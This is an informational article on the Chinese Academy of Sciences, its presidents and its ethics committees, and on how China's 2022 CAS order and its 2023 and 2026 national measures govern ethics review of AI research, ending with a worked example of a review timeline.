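# The Chinese Academy of Sciences, its leaders and its Science and Technology Ethics Committee on AI

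## The academy, its presidents and its three ethics bodies up to 2021

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院, CAS), founded in 1949, is China's largest state research organisation and its highest academic body in science. It runs research institutes and universities and advises the government on science and technology. Its academicians hold the most senior scientific title in the country. Its institutes also do a good deal of AI research, so its internal rules on research ethics matter outside the academy.

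The Science and Technology Ethics Committee (科技伦理委员会, "the Ethics Committee") oversees ethics review across CAS. Two other CAS bodies have very similar names, especially in English translation, and people often credit the Ethics Committee with AI guidance it did not write.

### Institutes, universities and academicians

CASAD (2024), the organisation of CAS academicians, divides CAS into a research network, a learned society that elects its members on merit, and a system of higher education. The current figures here come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Who We Are*. CAS has more than 100 research institutes and three universities, with over 100,000 students. It runs the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) itself, and shares ShanghaiTech University with the Shanghai city government. In July 2026 it had 888 academicians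 and 169 foreign members, and it led 47 of the country's large research facilities, more than half the national total. The only staff figure is an older one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Profile*, which lists 71,300 people, about 61,700 of them researchers.

Only a few of the institutes work mainly on AI. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and emerging technology, found that a small group of institutes publishes most of CAS's AI research. The top producers include the Institute of Computing Technology, the Institute of Automation and the separate Shenyang Institute of Automation. CAS's *Affiliations* now also lists an Institute of AI for Industries. CAS also helped found companies, including the AI firm iFLYTEK and the AI chip developer Cambricon. CSET's analysts think CAS's combined roles as a research organisation, a business and an arm of the bureaucracy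 complicate its mission. Ethics review is an obvious place for such complications, since the leaders who police AI research at CAS also want results from it.

The academicians (院士) form six Academic Divisions (学部), one of which is for information technology. According to the Academic Divisions (中国科学院学部), academician is the highest academic title the state confers in science and technology. The title is for life, and elections take place every two years.

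The Academic Divisions used to have much more power over the institutes than they do now. Wang Yangzong's history for their seventieth anniversary, *试谈中国科学院学部的初心使命及其历史贡献* (2025), describes how the 233 founding members of 1955 directed the institutes' scientific work. A 1981 charter went further and made the members' general assembly the highest decision-making body of CAS, but in January 1984 vice-premier Fang Yi announced that the assembly would instead be the state's highest advisory body on science and technology. As a result, the Divisions no longer have a direct connection with headquarters or the institutes, which Wang, a historian at CAS's own university, calls an institutional waste. This separation probably helps to explain why CAS has one ethics committee for its institutes and another for its academicians.

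The academicians have had some large successes as advisers. Wang traces the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research, to a letter that 89 members sent in 1981, and the state's "863" high-technology programme to a letter that four members sent to Deng Xiaoping in March 1986. Over the past ten years or so, the Divisions have organised nearly 400 advisory reports and proposals. Wang does not say how many the government acted on.

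### Bai Chunli, Hou Jianguo and Wu Zhaohui

The president of CAS is also secretary of its Party group (党组), the Communist Party leadership group that makes the main decisions, and executive chair of the presidium, the academicians' governing board. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Leadership* lists all five vice-presidents, the secretary-general and the resident inspector from the Party's disciplinary commission as members of the Party group. So when the Party group issues an order on ethics, as it did in October 2022, there is no separate management that might disagree.

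Bai Chunli, president from 2011, rose through CAS's chemistry institute and had been a vice-president since 1996, according to the biographical database China Vitae. In a June 2014 interview with the state news agency Xinhua about a reform of the academician system (Wu Jingjing, 2014, *排除干扰 回归学术 坚守本质*), he conceded that non-academic factors had interfered with elections. The revised charter added a final vote by all academicians and improved the way for members to leave.

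Hou Jianguo succeeded Bai in December 2020. According to Stephen Chen's *China's big task for a scientist of 'small things'*, Hou was born in 1959 in Pingtan, a fishing town in Fujian, and first worked as a fitter in a small factory. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Jianguo Hou* describes his education and later career. He studied physics at USTC from 1978, took his doctorate in 1989, and worked as a physical chemist on nanomaterials and single molecules. He was president of USTC from 2008 to 2015, then served as vice-minister of science and technology and later worked in the Guangxi region and the national quality-inspection agency. He returned to CAS as a vice-president in 2018. As president, he took charge of an organisation whose annual budget Chen put at nearly 100 billion yuan (US$15.2 billion).

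Hou was still president and Party secretary on 13 November 2026, when he lectured CAS officials and researchers on the latest plenary meeting of the Party's Central Committee, according to *中国科学院举行学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神宣讲报告会* (2026) in China Science Daily, a newspaper that belongs to CAS. He told them to apply strict Party discipline at every stage of research. His authority over the academicians is also political. Ke Xun (2026) reports in *中国科学院召开第二十二次院士大会全体会议* that in July 2026 Hou presented the presidium's report to a general assembly that 573 academicians attended, and listed stronger Party leadership of the Academic Divisions among the work of the previous five years.

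In October 2026 Hou also became president-elect of The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), when its fellows chose a new council. TWAS is based in Trieste, supports research and training in developing countries, and has more than 1,400 fellows from 112 countries, according to China Science Daily's *侯建国当选发展中国家科学院院长* (2026). Chen had expected Hou to spend much of his presidency of the Chinese Academy of Sciences defending international cooperation against boycotts and sanctions, and TWAS gives him a second platform for that.

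Wu Zhaohui is the vice-president most relevant to AI. He has a doctorate in computer science and is the only computer scientist among the president and vice-presidents. He is deputy secretary of the Party group, where he ranks directly below Hou, and secretary-general of the executive committee of the academicians' presidium. He chaired the July assembly and the November lecture.

### Telling the ethics bodies apart

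According to Wang, the academicians' presidium set up its own committee on scientific conduct (学部科学道德建设委员会, the academicians' ethics committee) in November 1996. The committee wrote a code of self-discipline in 2001, procedures for dealing with violations in 2004 and a further code of conduct in 2014. One of these, probably the 2001 code, became known as the "10 commandments", and John Scott reported that under it scientists had to put the state, the people and mankind above everything else. The committee's tasks also include investigating members and organising research on the ethics of science and technology, according to the CASAD's *Enforcement of Scientific Ethics*. It has held a yearly ethics seminar since 2011.

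When the academician Chen Yiyu spoke for this committee at the 2010 general assembly, People's Daily Online (2010) called it the Committee for the Enforcement of Scientific Ethics of CAS. A reader who knows no Chinese would naturally mistake that for the name of an ethics committee over the whole academy.

The Research Integrity Committee (科研道德委员会) deals with misconduct, such as fabricated data and plagiarism. It almost certainly began under Bai's predecessor, Lu Yongxiang. During his presidency, CAS published a code of conduct and set up a central committee, and others in nearly all its institutes, to investigate allegations. *New ethics guidelines for China's researchers*, a news report of the time, called the central body a "scientific ethics committee". Fang Shimin, a well-known critic of scientific fraud, warned in the same report that new rules could be "merely useless ornaments" without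 punishments.

Since 2018 the Research Integrity Committee has also published "integrity reminders", short lists of things to do and avoid. The first, *关于在学术论文署名中常见问题或错误的诚信提醒* (2018), covered authorship and objected to honorary and gift authors. A later one, *关于在科研活动中规范使用人工智能技术的诚信提醒* (2024), covers how staff and students may use AI in their research. It is the best known of the documents that people attribute to the wrong body.

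The Ethics Committee deals with research that may harm people, animals, the environment or public order, even if its data are honest. Under rules set out by the CAS Party group (2022), it coordinates ethics review in CAS's units, meaning its institutes, universities and companies. If a unit or its head is suspected of an ethics violation, the Research Integrity Committee's office investigates. Under the same rules, complaints against academicians go to the academicians' ethics committee, which asks the academician's employer to establish the facts. This rule matters because many academicians work at universities outside CAS, where the Ethics Committee has no authority.

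| Body | Who sits on it | Whom it covers | What it issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Committee (科技伦理委员会) | The 2022 order gives no names | CAS institutes, universities and companies | Decisions on ethics review, including second reviews and orders to correct faults |
| Research Integrity Committee (科研道德委员会) | Its reminders give no names | CAS staff and students; units and their heads in misconduct cases | "Integrity reminders", on subjects from authorship to AI |
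| Academicians' ethics committee (学部科学道德建设委员会) | Academicians speak for it, such as Chen Yiyu in 2010 | All CAS academicians, whoever employs them | Codes of conduct, ethics studies and seminars |

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS, 中国科学院) does not always keep these bodies apart. Integrity and ethics shared one annual meeting in 2025, according to its supervision website. An English-language CAS ethics page describes a "General Assembly of Science and Ethics Committee", which meets every two years, usually in late June, as the highest ethics body. The 2022 order has no such assembly. The page's text looks like a description of the academicians' general assembly with the name changed.

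### The biomedical reminder of 2019

Before the 2022 order, the Research Integrity Committee told CAS institutes how to run ethics review, but only for biomedicine. It issued *关于在生物医学研究中恪守科研伦理的诚信提醒* (2019) on 30 April, five months after the scientist He Jiankui, who did not work for CAS, announced the birth of gene-edited babies. The committee did not mention the case, but it said that researchers should publicise biomedical results only after ethics review and acceptance by other scientists.

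The first of the reminder's nine points makes each unit responsible for its own research ethics and its legal representative answerable in law. Units that do biomedical research should set up an ethics committee, protect its independence, and bring in outsiders such as lawyers, philosophers, sociologists and medical staff. Project leaders must apply before work starts and apply again if they change the protocol or widen the study. The CAS unit's own committee must review a project even if a foreign partner's committee has approved it. The remaining points cover knowledge of the relevant law and the protection of participants' data.

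Two of the prohibitions presumably address things that had been happening in CAS institutes, since the Research Integrity Committee said it had drawn its list from faulty practices in ethics review and common problems in biomedical research. No individual may sign a review document on an ethics committee's behalf unless the committee has agreed to it collectively. A committee should also refuse projects that are under way or finished, and should not give "supplementary" approval when a researcher needs it for a paper or a prize.

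The reminder was weak as regulation, with no register of committees, no inspection and no penalties of its own. It did not cover AI, but CAS later extended its basic design to AI, with a committee in each unit and approval before work begins.

### AI ethics in the CAS Bulletin, 2021

CAS's policy and strategy journal, the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences*, ran a special section on the governance of science and technology ethics in its eleventh issue of 2021. The article on AI was *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策* ("Analysis and Strategy of AI Ethical Problems"), by Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu (2021). Zhang Zhaoxiang and Tan worked at the Institute of Automation, and Zhang Jiyu at the law school of Renmin University. Tan, an academician, specialised in biometrics and video understanding, which both raise privacy problems. An ethics research project of the Academic Divisions funded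 the work, so it comes from the academicians' side of CAS and is not a statement by the Ethics Committee.

The authors begin with what kind of thing AI is, using four classes of machine from James Moor, a founder of computer ethics. The simplest machines only have ethical effects on the world, and the second class has safety designed in. The third can act on its understanding of ethical rules as circumstances change, and the fourth, full ethical agents, would have free will, as a person does. The authors refer to Hegel in arguing that only a being with free will can bear responsibility. Present AI has no free will, so they treat it as a tool rather than a subject and leave full ethical agents out of their proposals.

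They then list ten risks:

1. Defects or badly chosen values in an AI system can kill or injure. Their example is the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, which they blame on a decision to have the software ignore objects it took for leaves or plastic bags, for the sake of passengers' comfort.
2. Biased data and algorithms can create or widen discrimination.
3. Misuse of AI can violate privacy.
4. Opaque algorithms weaken people's right to know how decisions about them came about, and to challenge them.
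5. Targeted content, automated fake news and deepfakes can distort public debate and politics.
6. Firms can use algorithms to collude or discriminate in ways that are hard to prove.
7. Algorithmic decisions on matters such as credit or pre-trial detention shift power away from citizens.
8. AI at work can erode labour rights, and may cause mass structural unemployment.
9. Security flaws can leak data, stop factories or paralyse traffic.
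10. AI weapons can worsen global inequality and threaten peace.

The list dates from 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and almost all the harms in it come from what people do with AI or from careless design. The first risk comes closest to what safety researchers call misalignment, where a system pursues something its makers did not intend, but no item concerns a system that escapes human control. Calling AI a tool settles who is responsible for the damage, but a system without free will can still be unpredictable and do something nobody wanted.

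The paper contrasts two approaches to governing AI. The first sets AI against human rights and welfare, and so concentrates on reviewing and restricting AI systems. The paper describes the European Commission's 2019 guidelines as an example. The second treats AI as one part of a social system in which user training, the law and institutions can also change. The paper favours the second approach, together with the Chinese government's principle of "inclusive and prudent" regulation, under which officials should neither simply ban a new technology nor leave it alone.

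Their proposals come under five headings. In education, they want better public understanding of AI, ethics training for scientists, lifelong training for workers whose jobs are at risk, and schooling that relies less on imparting knowledge. The technical proposals cover privacy-preserving computation, fairer and more explainable algorithms, and standards. In law, they ask for enforcement of China's new statutes on data security and personal information, legislation on self-driving cars, and study of when to require algorithm audits or certification. Internationally, they want China to help write global rules, but also to compete by getting Chinese patents into international standards and gaining a stronger voice.

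The remaining heading, ethical norms, is the most relevant to what CAS did next. Here Zhang and colleagues called for detailed guidelines in the main fields of AI, regular assessment of new applications by a national ethics committee, and ethics committees inside AI institutes and companies. These internal committees would assess and monitor risk from design through use and respond to problems as they arose. In October 2022 the Party group ordered every CAS unit working on AI to set up an ethics review committee. It cited a policy document from the central Party and government offices as the reason and did not mention the article.

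## The Ethics Committee's powers and membership under the 2022 order

### The national Opinions of March 2022

The policy document behind the Party group's order was the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (关于加强科技伦理治理的意见, "the national Opinions"). The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it jointly, and the state news agency, Xinhua, published the text on 20 March 2022. Xinhua's *Sci-tech ethics guideline to effectively prevent risks* (2022) described it as the country's first national guideline on science and technology ethics. The science ministry had released a draft in July 2021 under the weightier title of "Guiding Opinions", according to a translator's note in CSET's full English translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025).

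The two offices said China needed the policy because ethical problems were growing along with Chinese science, while the arrangements for dealing with them were incomplete and uneven between fields. They put the main responsibility on the universities, research institutions, hospitals and companies that do the research. Each should set up an ethics review committee if its situation calls for one, and must do so if it works in life sciences, medicine, AI or another ethically sensitive area. An institution that cannot run its own committee must commission another institution's committee.

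AI was also among the fields that were to get their own ethical guidelines, and among those in which officials were to study new legislation between 2021 and 2025. The offices gave no separate reason for naming it. Officials and experts quoted in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Guideline Will Enhance Oversight of Research in Frontier Fields* (2022) grouped it with life sciences and medicine as a frontier field where China wanted more oversight.

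Under the national Opinions, a committee must approve any research on people or laboratory animals, while other research needs only "an ethical risk assessment or review". An AI laboratory that never recruits volunteers could therefore have argued that it did not need a committee, but the explicit mention of AI rules out that argument.

The Opinions also allow authorities and funders to impose penalties by stopping a project, recovering its money, withdrawing honours and temporarily barring the person responsible from state-funded research. Government departments are to oversee ethics within their own systems, and CAS took on that role for its institutes, universities and companies seven months later.

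### From the Party group to the institutes

The Party group issued its trial opinions (科发党字〔2022〕44号) on 12 October 2022. The opinions put the Ethics Committee under the Party group's leadership and make the committee responsible for advice, review, regulation and coordination on ethics across CAS. The committee reports to the Party group once a year.

The units below the committee have the main responsibility for their own research. Each must name a senior person in charge, an office and full-time or part-time staff. Scientists must report violations they discover, and project leaders must keep to what the reviewers approved.

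The Supervision and Audit Bureau (监督与审计局), a headquarters department, handles much of the administration. The Party group divided its order into seven parts and assigned offices to each. The bureau is the only headquarters department with a role in all seven, and the only one assigned to two of them, the general management system and the oversight of units. By the end of 2025 CAS had renamed it the Audit and Supervision Bureau (审计与监督局), according to the academy's fourth-quarter report on its government websites, so a search for recent documents may require both names.

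The departments that approve and fund research also have duties. The approving body must manage the project, and those who take it on are accountable for it. Funding departments must require proof of ethics review from applicants and oversee ethics from the call for proposals to the publication of results. When CAS sets up a major project that raises typical ethical problems in a sensitive field, it must also include a research task on those problems. For a large AI programme, this could matter as much as the review itself, because it would pay people to study the risks during the work.

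The order also requires units to provide ethics training when students enrol, when staff join and when projects start. CAS universities must offer ethics courses, and CAS journals must check the ethics of the papers they publish.

### Which AI work needs review

The Party group told every unit working in life science and medicine, agriculture and environment, or AI to set up a review committee. The Party group itself added agriculture and environment, which are not on the national list. Any other unit whose research involves an ethically sensitive field also needs a committee. A unit may use a different name for its committee but must give it the resources to work independently.

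A committee's existence does not mean that every AI project goes before it. That depends on the ethics-sensitive fields, and the Party group's list of these never mentions algorithms or models. It does contain several descriptions that fit AI work:

- Research that affects basic rights such as privacy and informed consent, or that uses personal data, would cover face recognition and many training datasets.
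- Research that may affect people's health, their autonomy in making decisions or their values would cover recommendation systems and chatbots that give advice.
- Research on particular groups that may be unfair to them would cover software for scoring or sorting people.
- Research that conflicts with public security, cultural traditions or social order could cover the automatic generation of news or fake video.

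The Party group gave no examples of AI systems, and the ones here are illustrations. Its list is open-ended, so a unit's committee can add to it.

The list fits work on general-purpose models less well. A team that trains a model on public text, without volunteers or obviously personal data, could plausibly decide that none of the descriptions applies. A cautious committee might invoke public security. But the list doesn't mention systems that deceive their operators or act outside their control, so a project leader who reads it quickly would have little reason to consider those risks.

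In April 2026 the Suzhou Institute for Advanced Research, a branch of the CAS university USTC, closed part of this gap by issuing a charter for its ethics committee. The charter requires staff to apply for review before they begin research or teaching projects that raise questions of AI ethics, and it lists big data and AI among the fields it covers. The branch's guide for project applicants also requires anyone who builds a data model from existing patient records to apply for biomedical review. A team that trains a diagnostic program on old hospital files therefore needs approval even if it has no contact with patients.

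The charter cites the national Opinions, the 2023 Review Measures and other national rules and standards as its basis, but does not name the 2022 CAS order. So by 2026, at least one part of CAS was mainly following national rules on ethics.

### Registration, appeals and second reviews

The Ethics Committee's clearest power is over registration. A unit that sets up a review committee must send the Ethics Committee an application, the review committee's charter and working rules, and a list of its members with their employment histories. If the documents are in order, the Ethics Committee must register the review committee and announce the registration on its official website. If they are not, it must explain why, and the unit can correct them and apply again. A unit without a registered committee may not take on or carry out any project in an ethics-sensitive field.

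| What the unit must do | When |
|---|---|
| Register a new review committee, or report a change to an existing one | Within one month |
| Register again | After three years |
| Send an annual report on ethics to the Ethics Committee's office | By 31 January |
| Complete the ethics review of a project | Before the project starts |
| Register activities on the national high-risk list, with the review result | "Promptly", with no fixed number of days |

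Because of the three-year limit, a committee registered in late 2022 had to register again in late 2025. No published register has been found, so outsiders cannot check whether the Institute of Automation or the Institute of Computing Technology has a valid registration, or who reviews their projects. A national registration platform has also existed since late 2023, and the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China wrote its user manual.

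Unit committees normally decide by a vote at a meeting. An applicant who disagrees with the decision appeals first to the same committee, and can then ask the Ethics Committee to re-examine it. The order sets no time limit for either step and lets only the applicant appeal. A research participant or colleague who thinks a committee has been too lenient can only report a violation, if there is one.

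Expert re-examination (专家复核) is a check on lenient decisions, but only for activities on the national high-risk list. The unit must review these activities strictly, follow them as they develop and prepare for emergencies. The Ethics Committee must then bring in experts to re-examine the unit's decision, whether or not anyone has complained. This rule applied to nothing until the 2023 Review Measures introduced the list. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* names two kinds of AI on it: models able to sway public opinion, and systems that make decisions largely on their own where lives may be at risk.

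Projects that involve state secrets follow the secrecy rules of the state and of CAS, and the order leaves it unclear whether the Ethics Committee ever sees them.

### Inspections and penalties

The Ethics Committee learns about problems from the units' annual reports and from its own checks. Headquarters departments must report serious faults to it. The office that runs the Party group's internal inspections (巡视) must also treat ethics as a priority and pass on what it finds. These inspections probably worry institute directors more than the annual reports do.

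When the committee finds a fault, it can order the unit to correct it by a deadline. If the unit does too little or refuses, the committee can "handle" the matter or send it to another department. The Party group did not define "handle". It did not say, for example, that the committee may cancel a unit's registration, which would be the obvious penalty because the unit would then lose its right to do sensitive research.

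The Party group classed ethics violations as research misconduct, and its examples are all ways of getting around a review: lying in an application, forging or altering a result, starting without approval, ignoring the reviewers' conditions, changing the protocol without asking, or hiding information about the review from a funder or journal. Harm by itself is not among the examples. If a committee honestly approved an AI system, the team kept to the plan, and the system later injured someone, probably no one would have committed a violation in this sense.

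The Ethics Committee does not investigate suspects. A unit's own research integrity committee or academic committee investigates ordinary researchers, and cases against units, their heads and academicians go to the other two CAS ethics bodies. On paper, this separates the people who approve research from those who investigate it. The weak point is that an institute has to investigate its own ordinary researchers, perhaps over projects that bring it money and prestige.

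### The chair and the missing list of members

CAS does not seem to have announced when it founded the Ethics Committee, but the Party group described it as an existing body in October 2022. It may be much younger than the Research Integrity Committee, which was in its third term by 2025, according to the supervision bureau's home page.

The chair is the only member known by name. On 9 April 2025, He Hongping (何宏平), a vice-president of CAS, spoke at the academy's annual meeting on research integrity and ethics as chair of both the Ethics Committee and the Research Integrity Committee. The bureau published an account of the meeting, which the Institute of Physics reprinted in its discipline newsletter, *清风物语* (2025). No later report of the chair has been found, so it is unclear whether He Hongping still holds the post in December 2026. Wu Zhaohui, the computer scientist among the vice-presidents,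 was not the chair in 2025.

One person is in charge of both committees, so the division of labour between them is less strict than the 2022 order suggests. Integrity also took up more of the April meeting than ethics did. USTC described how it governs ethics, while the Institute of Physics spoke about keeping raw data and the academy's documentation centre spoke about retracted papers. The person in charge then named the units with the most conspicuous integrity problems of 2024. The account of the meeting has no similar list for ethics and does not mention AI.

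Under the 2022 order, annual reports go to an office of the Ethics Committee, but the order does not specify where that office is. The Supervision and Audit Bureau most likely provides it, since the bureau has a role in all seven sections of the order and posts news about the committee on its website.

No list of the other members is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee includes anyone who understands modern AI systems, or any lawyers, ethicists or people from outside CAS. They also cannot tell how many members manage institutes whose projects the committee might review, or whether those members step aside when that happens. CAS asks more of its units, which must submit their members' employment histories and were instructed in the 2019 biomedical reminder to bring in outside experts.

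The English-language CAS page on ethics does not help to fill the gap, and it is unclear which body it means by the biennial "General Assembly of Science and Ethics Committee". The academicians' general assembly is still the most likely candidate, since it also meets in even-numbered years, most recently in July 2026. Another candidate is the international ethics symposium that the academicians' ethics committee has held every second year since 2024. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *2026 International Symposium on Ethics in Science and Technology* (2026), the first took place in Shanghai and the second was to be in Haikou. But the Shanghai meeting was in October, and the ethics page gives late June as the usual date. The ethics page also includes comments by scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a different institution, so it is a poor guide to who does what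 at CAS.

### Can the committee say no?

The Ethics Committee oversees research for the people who most want that research to succeed. It works under the leadership of the Party group, which told units to let their review committees work independently but did not say the same of the Ethics Committee. In 2025 the committee's chair was a CAS vice-president. Vice-presidents normally belong to the Party group, so he very probably reported to a body he sat on.

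In a speech in April 2025, He asked units to take ethics review seriously and punish violations. He said the aim was a clean environment for "seizing the commanding heights" of science and technology, which CAS's leaders called the academy's core task in another item in the same newsletter. AI must be one of those heights. A chair who values ethics review because it helps CAS take the lead will find it easy to act against a dishonest researcher, but much harder to hold back a leading AI project that is dangerous but honest and well run.

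The same arrangement exists at lower levels. The 2019 reminder had biomedical committees report regularly to their institute's management meeting. At USTC's Suzhou branch, a joint meeting of Party and administrative leaders approved the ethics committee's charter. Nobody in this chain, from the project to the Party group, has to come from outside CAS, except perhaps the experts who re-examine high-risk work.

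There is also a good argument for relying on a vice-president rather than an independent panel of philosophers and lawyers. Fang Shimin's old complaint about Chinese research ethics was that rules without punishments were ornamental, and such a panel could easily become so too. Institute directors can ignore advice more easily than they can ignore a vice-president who can bar them from whole areas of research and who receives leads from Party inspectors. Few outside ethics boards could assemble the audience of April 2025, when the Party's resident disciplinary officials sat in the main hall in Beijing and representatives of CAS's branches, institutes and two of its universities followed by video.

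Both arguments seem right, but about different cases. The committee's closeness to the leadership should help when a researcher or an institute cuts corners and headquarters would be embarrassed to find out. It doesn't help when headquarters itself has chosen the project. Frontier AI is likely to produce cases of the second sort, because a scientist can hardly obtain the computing power and money that large models need without the leadership's support. A fair test would be how many AI projects the unit committees had refused or changed, and how often the Ethics Committee had overruled them. The annual reports may well contain such figures, but CAS does not appear to have released any.

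Independent review is also of little use if the reviewers do not understand the work. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told Zhang Fan (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that the ability of institutions' ethics committees varies widely, and that a committee without the right specialist should at least hire an independent adviser. Liu was speaking about medicine and gave brain-computer interfaces and stem cells as examples. The problem is probably worse at AI institutes, where the people best able to judge a new model are often the ones who built it, and their colleagues may hope to use it.

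## National ethics review rules from 2023 to 2026 and how they apply to CAS

When the CAS Party group issued its ethics order in October 2022, China had a national policy on research ethics but no common procedure for ethics reviews. Ten national bodies issued one a year later, in the 2023 Review Measures (科技伦理审查办法（试行）). The science ministry led the group, which also included CAS, the ministries for education, industry, agriculture and health, the academies of social sciences and engineering, the national association for science and technology, and the military's science and technology committee. According to the issuing notice, dated 7 September 2023, the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission had agreed to the text. The science ministry published it on 8 October, and it took effect on 1 December.

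A second set of rules, covering only AI, followed in 2026, and CAS signed it too. CAS therefore helps write the national rules, supervises its institutes under them, and runs those institutes.

### How a review works under the 2023 Measures

Research needs an ethics review if it involves people or laboratory animals. Research on people includes any work that uses personal data, so it covers much AI research. Other research needs a review if it may endanger life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. In CSET's translation, the standards for work on data and algorithms require that the design and use of a model be fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and that the team have a plan for emergencies.

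A review committee has at least seven members, who serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. It must include scientists from the field, people with a background in ethics and law, members of different genders, and members from other institutions. At least five members must attend a meeting, and approval requires the votes of two-thirds of those present. Outside advisers may speak but not vote. Members with a conflict of interest must step aside.

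The committee normally has 30 days from accepting an application to approve it, approve it with changes, ask to see it again after changes, or refuse it. It checks approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them. Two members can review a low-risk project, but if they disagree, have doubts or want to refuse it, the case goes to a full meeting.

The authorities may punish ethics committee members who show favouritism, neglect their duties or help to falsify documents, as well as researchers who start work without approval or go beyond what the committee approved.

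### What the rules let CAS do

The 2023 Measures mention CAS only in the list of issuers. Provincial authorities and the departments in charge of each "system" supervise ethics review at the institutions that belong to them. This makes CAS the natural supervisor of its own institutes, but the Measures define these departments as the State Council ministries in charge of an industry, and CAS is not a ministry. CAS had already given its Ethics Committee the supervising role in 2022, and no ministry appears to have objected.

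If CAS counts as a supervising department, it can write more detailed rules for its own system, organise second reviews of high-risk projects and take charge of major ethics cases. When an institute or its head is the suspect, CAS investigates because it is the body above the institute.

CAS has used its rule-making power to go further than the national text on one point. Article 4 of the Measures requires an institution that works on AI to have a committee only if its research involves an ethics-sensitive field. The Party group's order joins the two conditions with 以及 ("as well as"), and the most natural reading is that either one is enough. An institute that designs AI chips and never handles personal data could therefore argue that it needs no committee under the national rule, but that argument would be hard to make under the CAS order. The CAS version is also easier to enforce, because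 nobody has to settle what counts as sensitive before checking whether an AI institute has a committee.

### AI on the high-risk list

The 2023 list of research that needs expert re-examination has seven entries. Four concern biology and medicine, such as altering the genes of human embryos and clinical studies of implanted brain-computer interfaces. The other three cover AI:

- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect a person's behaviour, feelings or health
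- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer how society thinks
- automated decision systems with a high degree of autonomy, where safety or health is at risk

All three entries refer to research and development, so a project can need a second review long before anyone uses the product. The entries are defined by what a system is for and whom it may affect, not by how capable it is. No entry covers a model that could help someone make a weapon, or one that might deceive its operators. A powerful general-purpose model would most likely come under the second entry, since a chatbot with many users can influence opinion. Reviewers would then assess it mainly as a risk to public opinion.

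The second review is also limited to whether the first committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, so the panel does not redo the full review. In judging reasonableness, it must take account of "the actual situation of China's S&T development". A panel that wanted to approve a risky but prestigious project could find some support in that phrase.

### The AI Review Measures of 2026

The 2026 AI Review Measures (人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）) are dated 20 March 2026 and took effect at once. They became public in early April, when Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that ten departments had released them. This time the industry ministry led. The notice in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) lists CAS as the ninth issuer and is addressed to CAS units as well as provincial authorities, so the rules apply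 to CAS institutes as well as companies.

The 2023 Measures remain in force underneath. The industry ministry's science and technology department described them as the general rules for all fields, which the new text adapts to AI in its scope, application papers, review criteria and simplified procedure. Where the AI rules are silent, the 2023 Measures apply. Wei Yiming, whom Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, quoted as an expert on industry and information technology, called the new rules an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing framework. That seems right. Each institution's own committee still does most of the reviewing, and most of the deadlines are the same as before. The main changes are the addition of service centres and more specific questions for reviewers. The final text groups these questions under six headings:

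- *Human well-being.* Does the work have scientific and social value, and are its risks reasonable for its benefits?
- *Fairness.* Are the choice of training data and the design of the system reasonable, and do they guard against discrimination and the exploitation of people by algorithms?
- *Control and trustworthiness.* Can the system cope with open environments, extreme cases and interference? Can users control it and intervene? Is there a plan for continuous monitoring and for emergencies?
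- *Transparency.* Does the team disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and try to make it explainable?
- *Accountability.* Do logs record what happened at every stage, and are the staff qualified?
- *Privacy.* Does the team protect personal data throughout?

The third heading is the part of Chinese ethics review closest to technical AI safety. A committee that took it seriously could ask for evidence that a model stays under its users' control in unusual conditions, but the rules set no tests or pass mark, so a committee could also accept a paragraph of assurances.

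A committee must now include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. It can approve a project, require changes and another review, or refuse it. The new rules no longer include the 2023 option of approving a project with changes. The unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) calls the second option "approval after modification", but the Chinese text requires another review after the changes.

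In a public emergency, a committee should finish the whole review within 72 hours. If the project is on the high-risk list, the committee should finish its own part within 36 hours.

Provincial authorities and central departments may set up the new service centres inside existing organisations, with full-time staff. The centres are meant to provide reviews, second reviews, training and advice to small companies and anyone else without a good ethics committee of their own. CAS could presumably host one, although there is no sign yet that it has.

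### What changed from the 2025 draft

The final rules are stricter in several places than the industry ministry's August 2025 draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The draft required only institutions "with the necessary prerequisites" to set up a committee, which would have given a reluctant institute an easy excuse not to. The final version returns to the 2023 test. Geopolitechs describes a committee as compulsory for every institution that develops AI, which is true under the most natural reading of the CAS order but overstates the national rule. The final rules also give privacy its own heading and bar a service centre from carrying out both the first and second reviews of the same project, which the draft had not ruled out.

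The final rules are weaker than the draft in one respect. The draft required applicants to assess the risks from "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, while the final version requires them to assess only the risks of its expected application. Reviewers can still ask about misuse and abuse under the general headings. But misuse is one of the main concerns with general-purpose AI, and an applicant who follows the form no longer has to address it.

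Under the 2023 Measures, a listed project could skip expert re-examination if regulators already controlled it through means such as formal approval and checked its ethics as part of that process. The AI rules explicitly add registration and filing to those means, in areas such as synthetic media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. The industry ministry presented this as a way to reduce the burden on companies, and it could exempt many commercial chatbots from expert re-examination. A research model that a CAS institute never offers to the public would probably not go through those filings, so the institute might face an extra check that a company with a popular product avoids.

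### A worked example

Suppose a CAS institute wants to develop software for driverless shuttle buses on public roads. The software would decide by itself when to brake and swerve.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Project leader | Before the project starts |
| First decision | Institute's committee | 30 days after it accepts the application, with extensions for complex cases |
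| Appeal, if the committee refuses or wants changes | Project leader | 3 working days, then 7 working days for a new decision if the grounds are sufficient |
| Expert re-examination | Outside panel | 30 days after the request arrives |
| Final decision | Institute's committee | None fixed |
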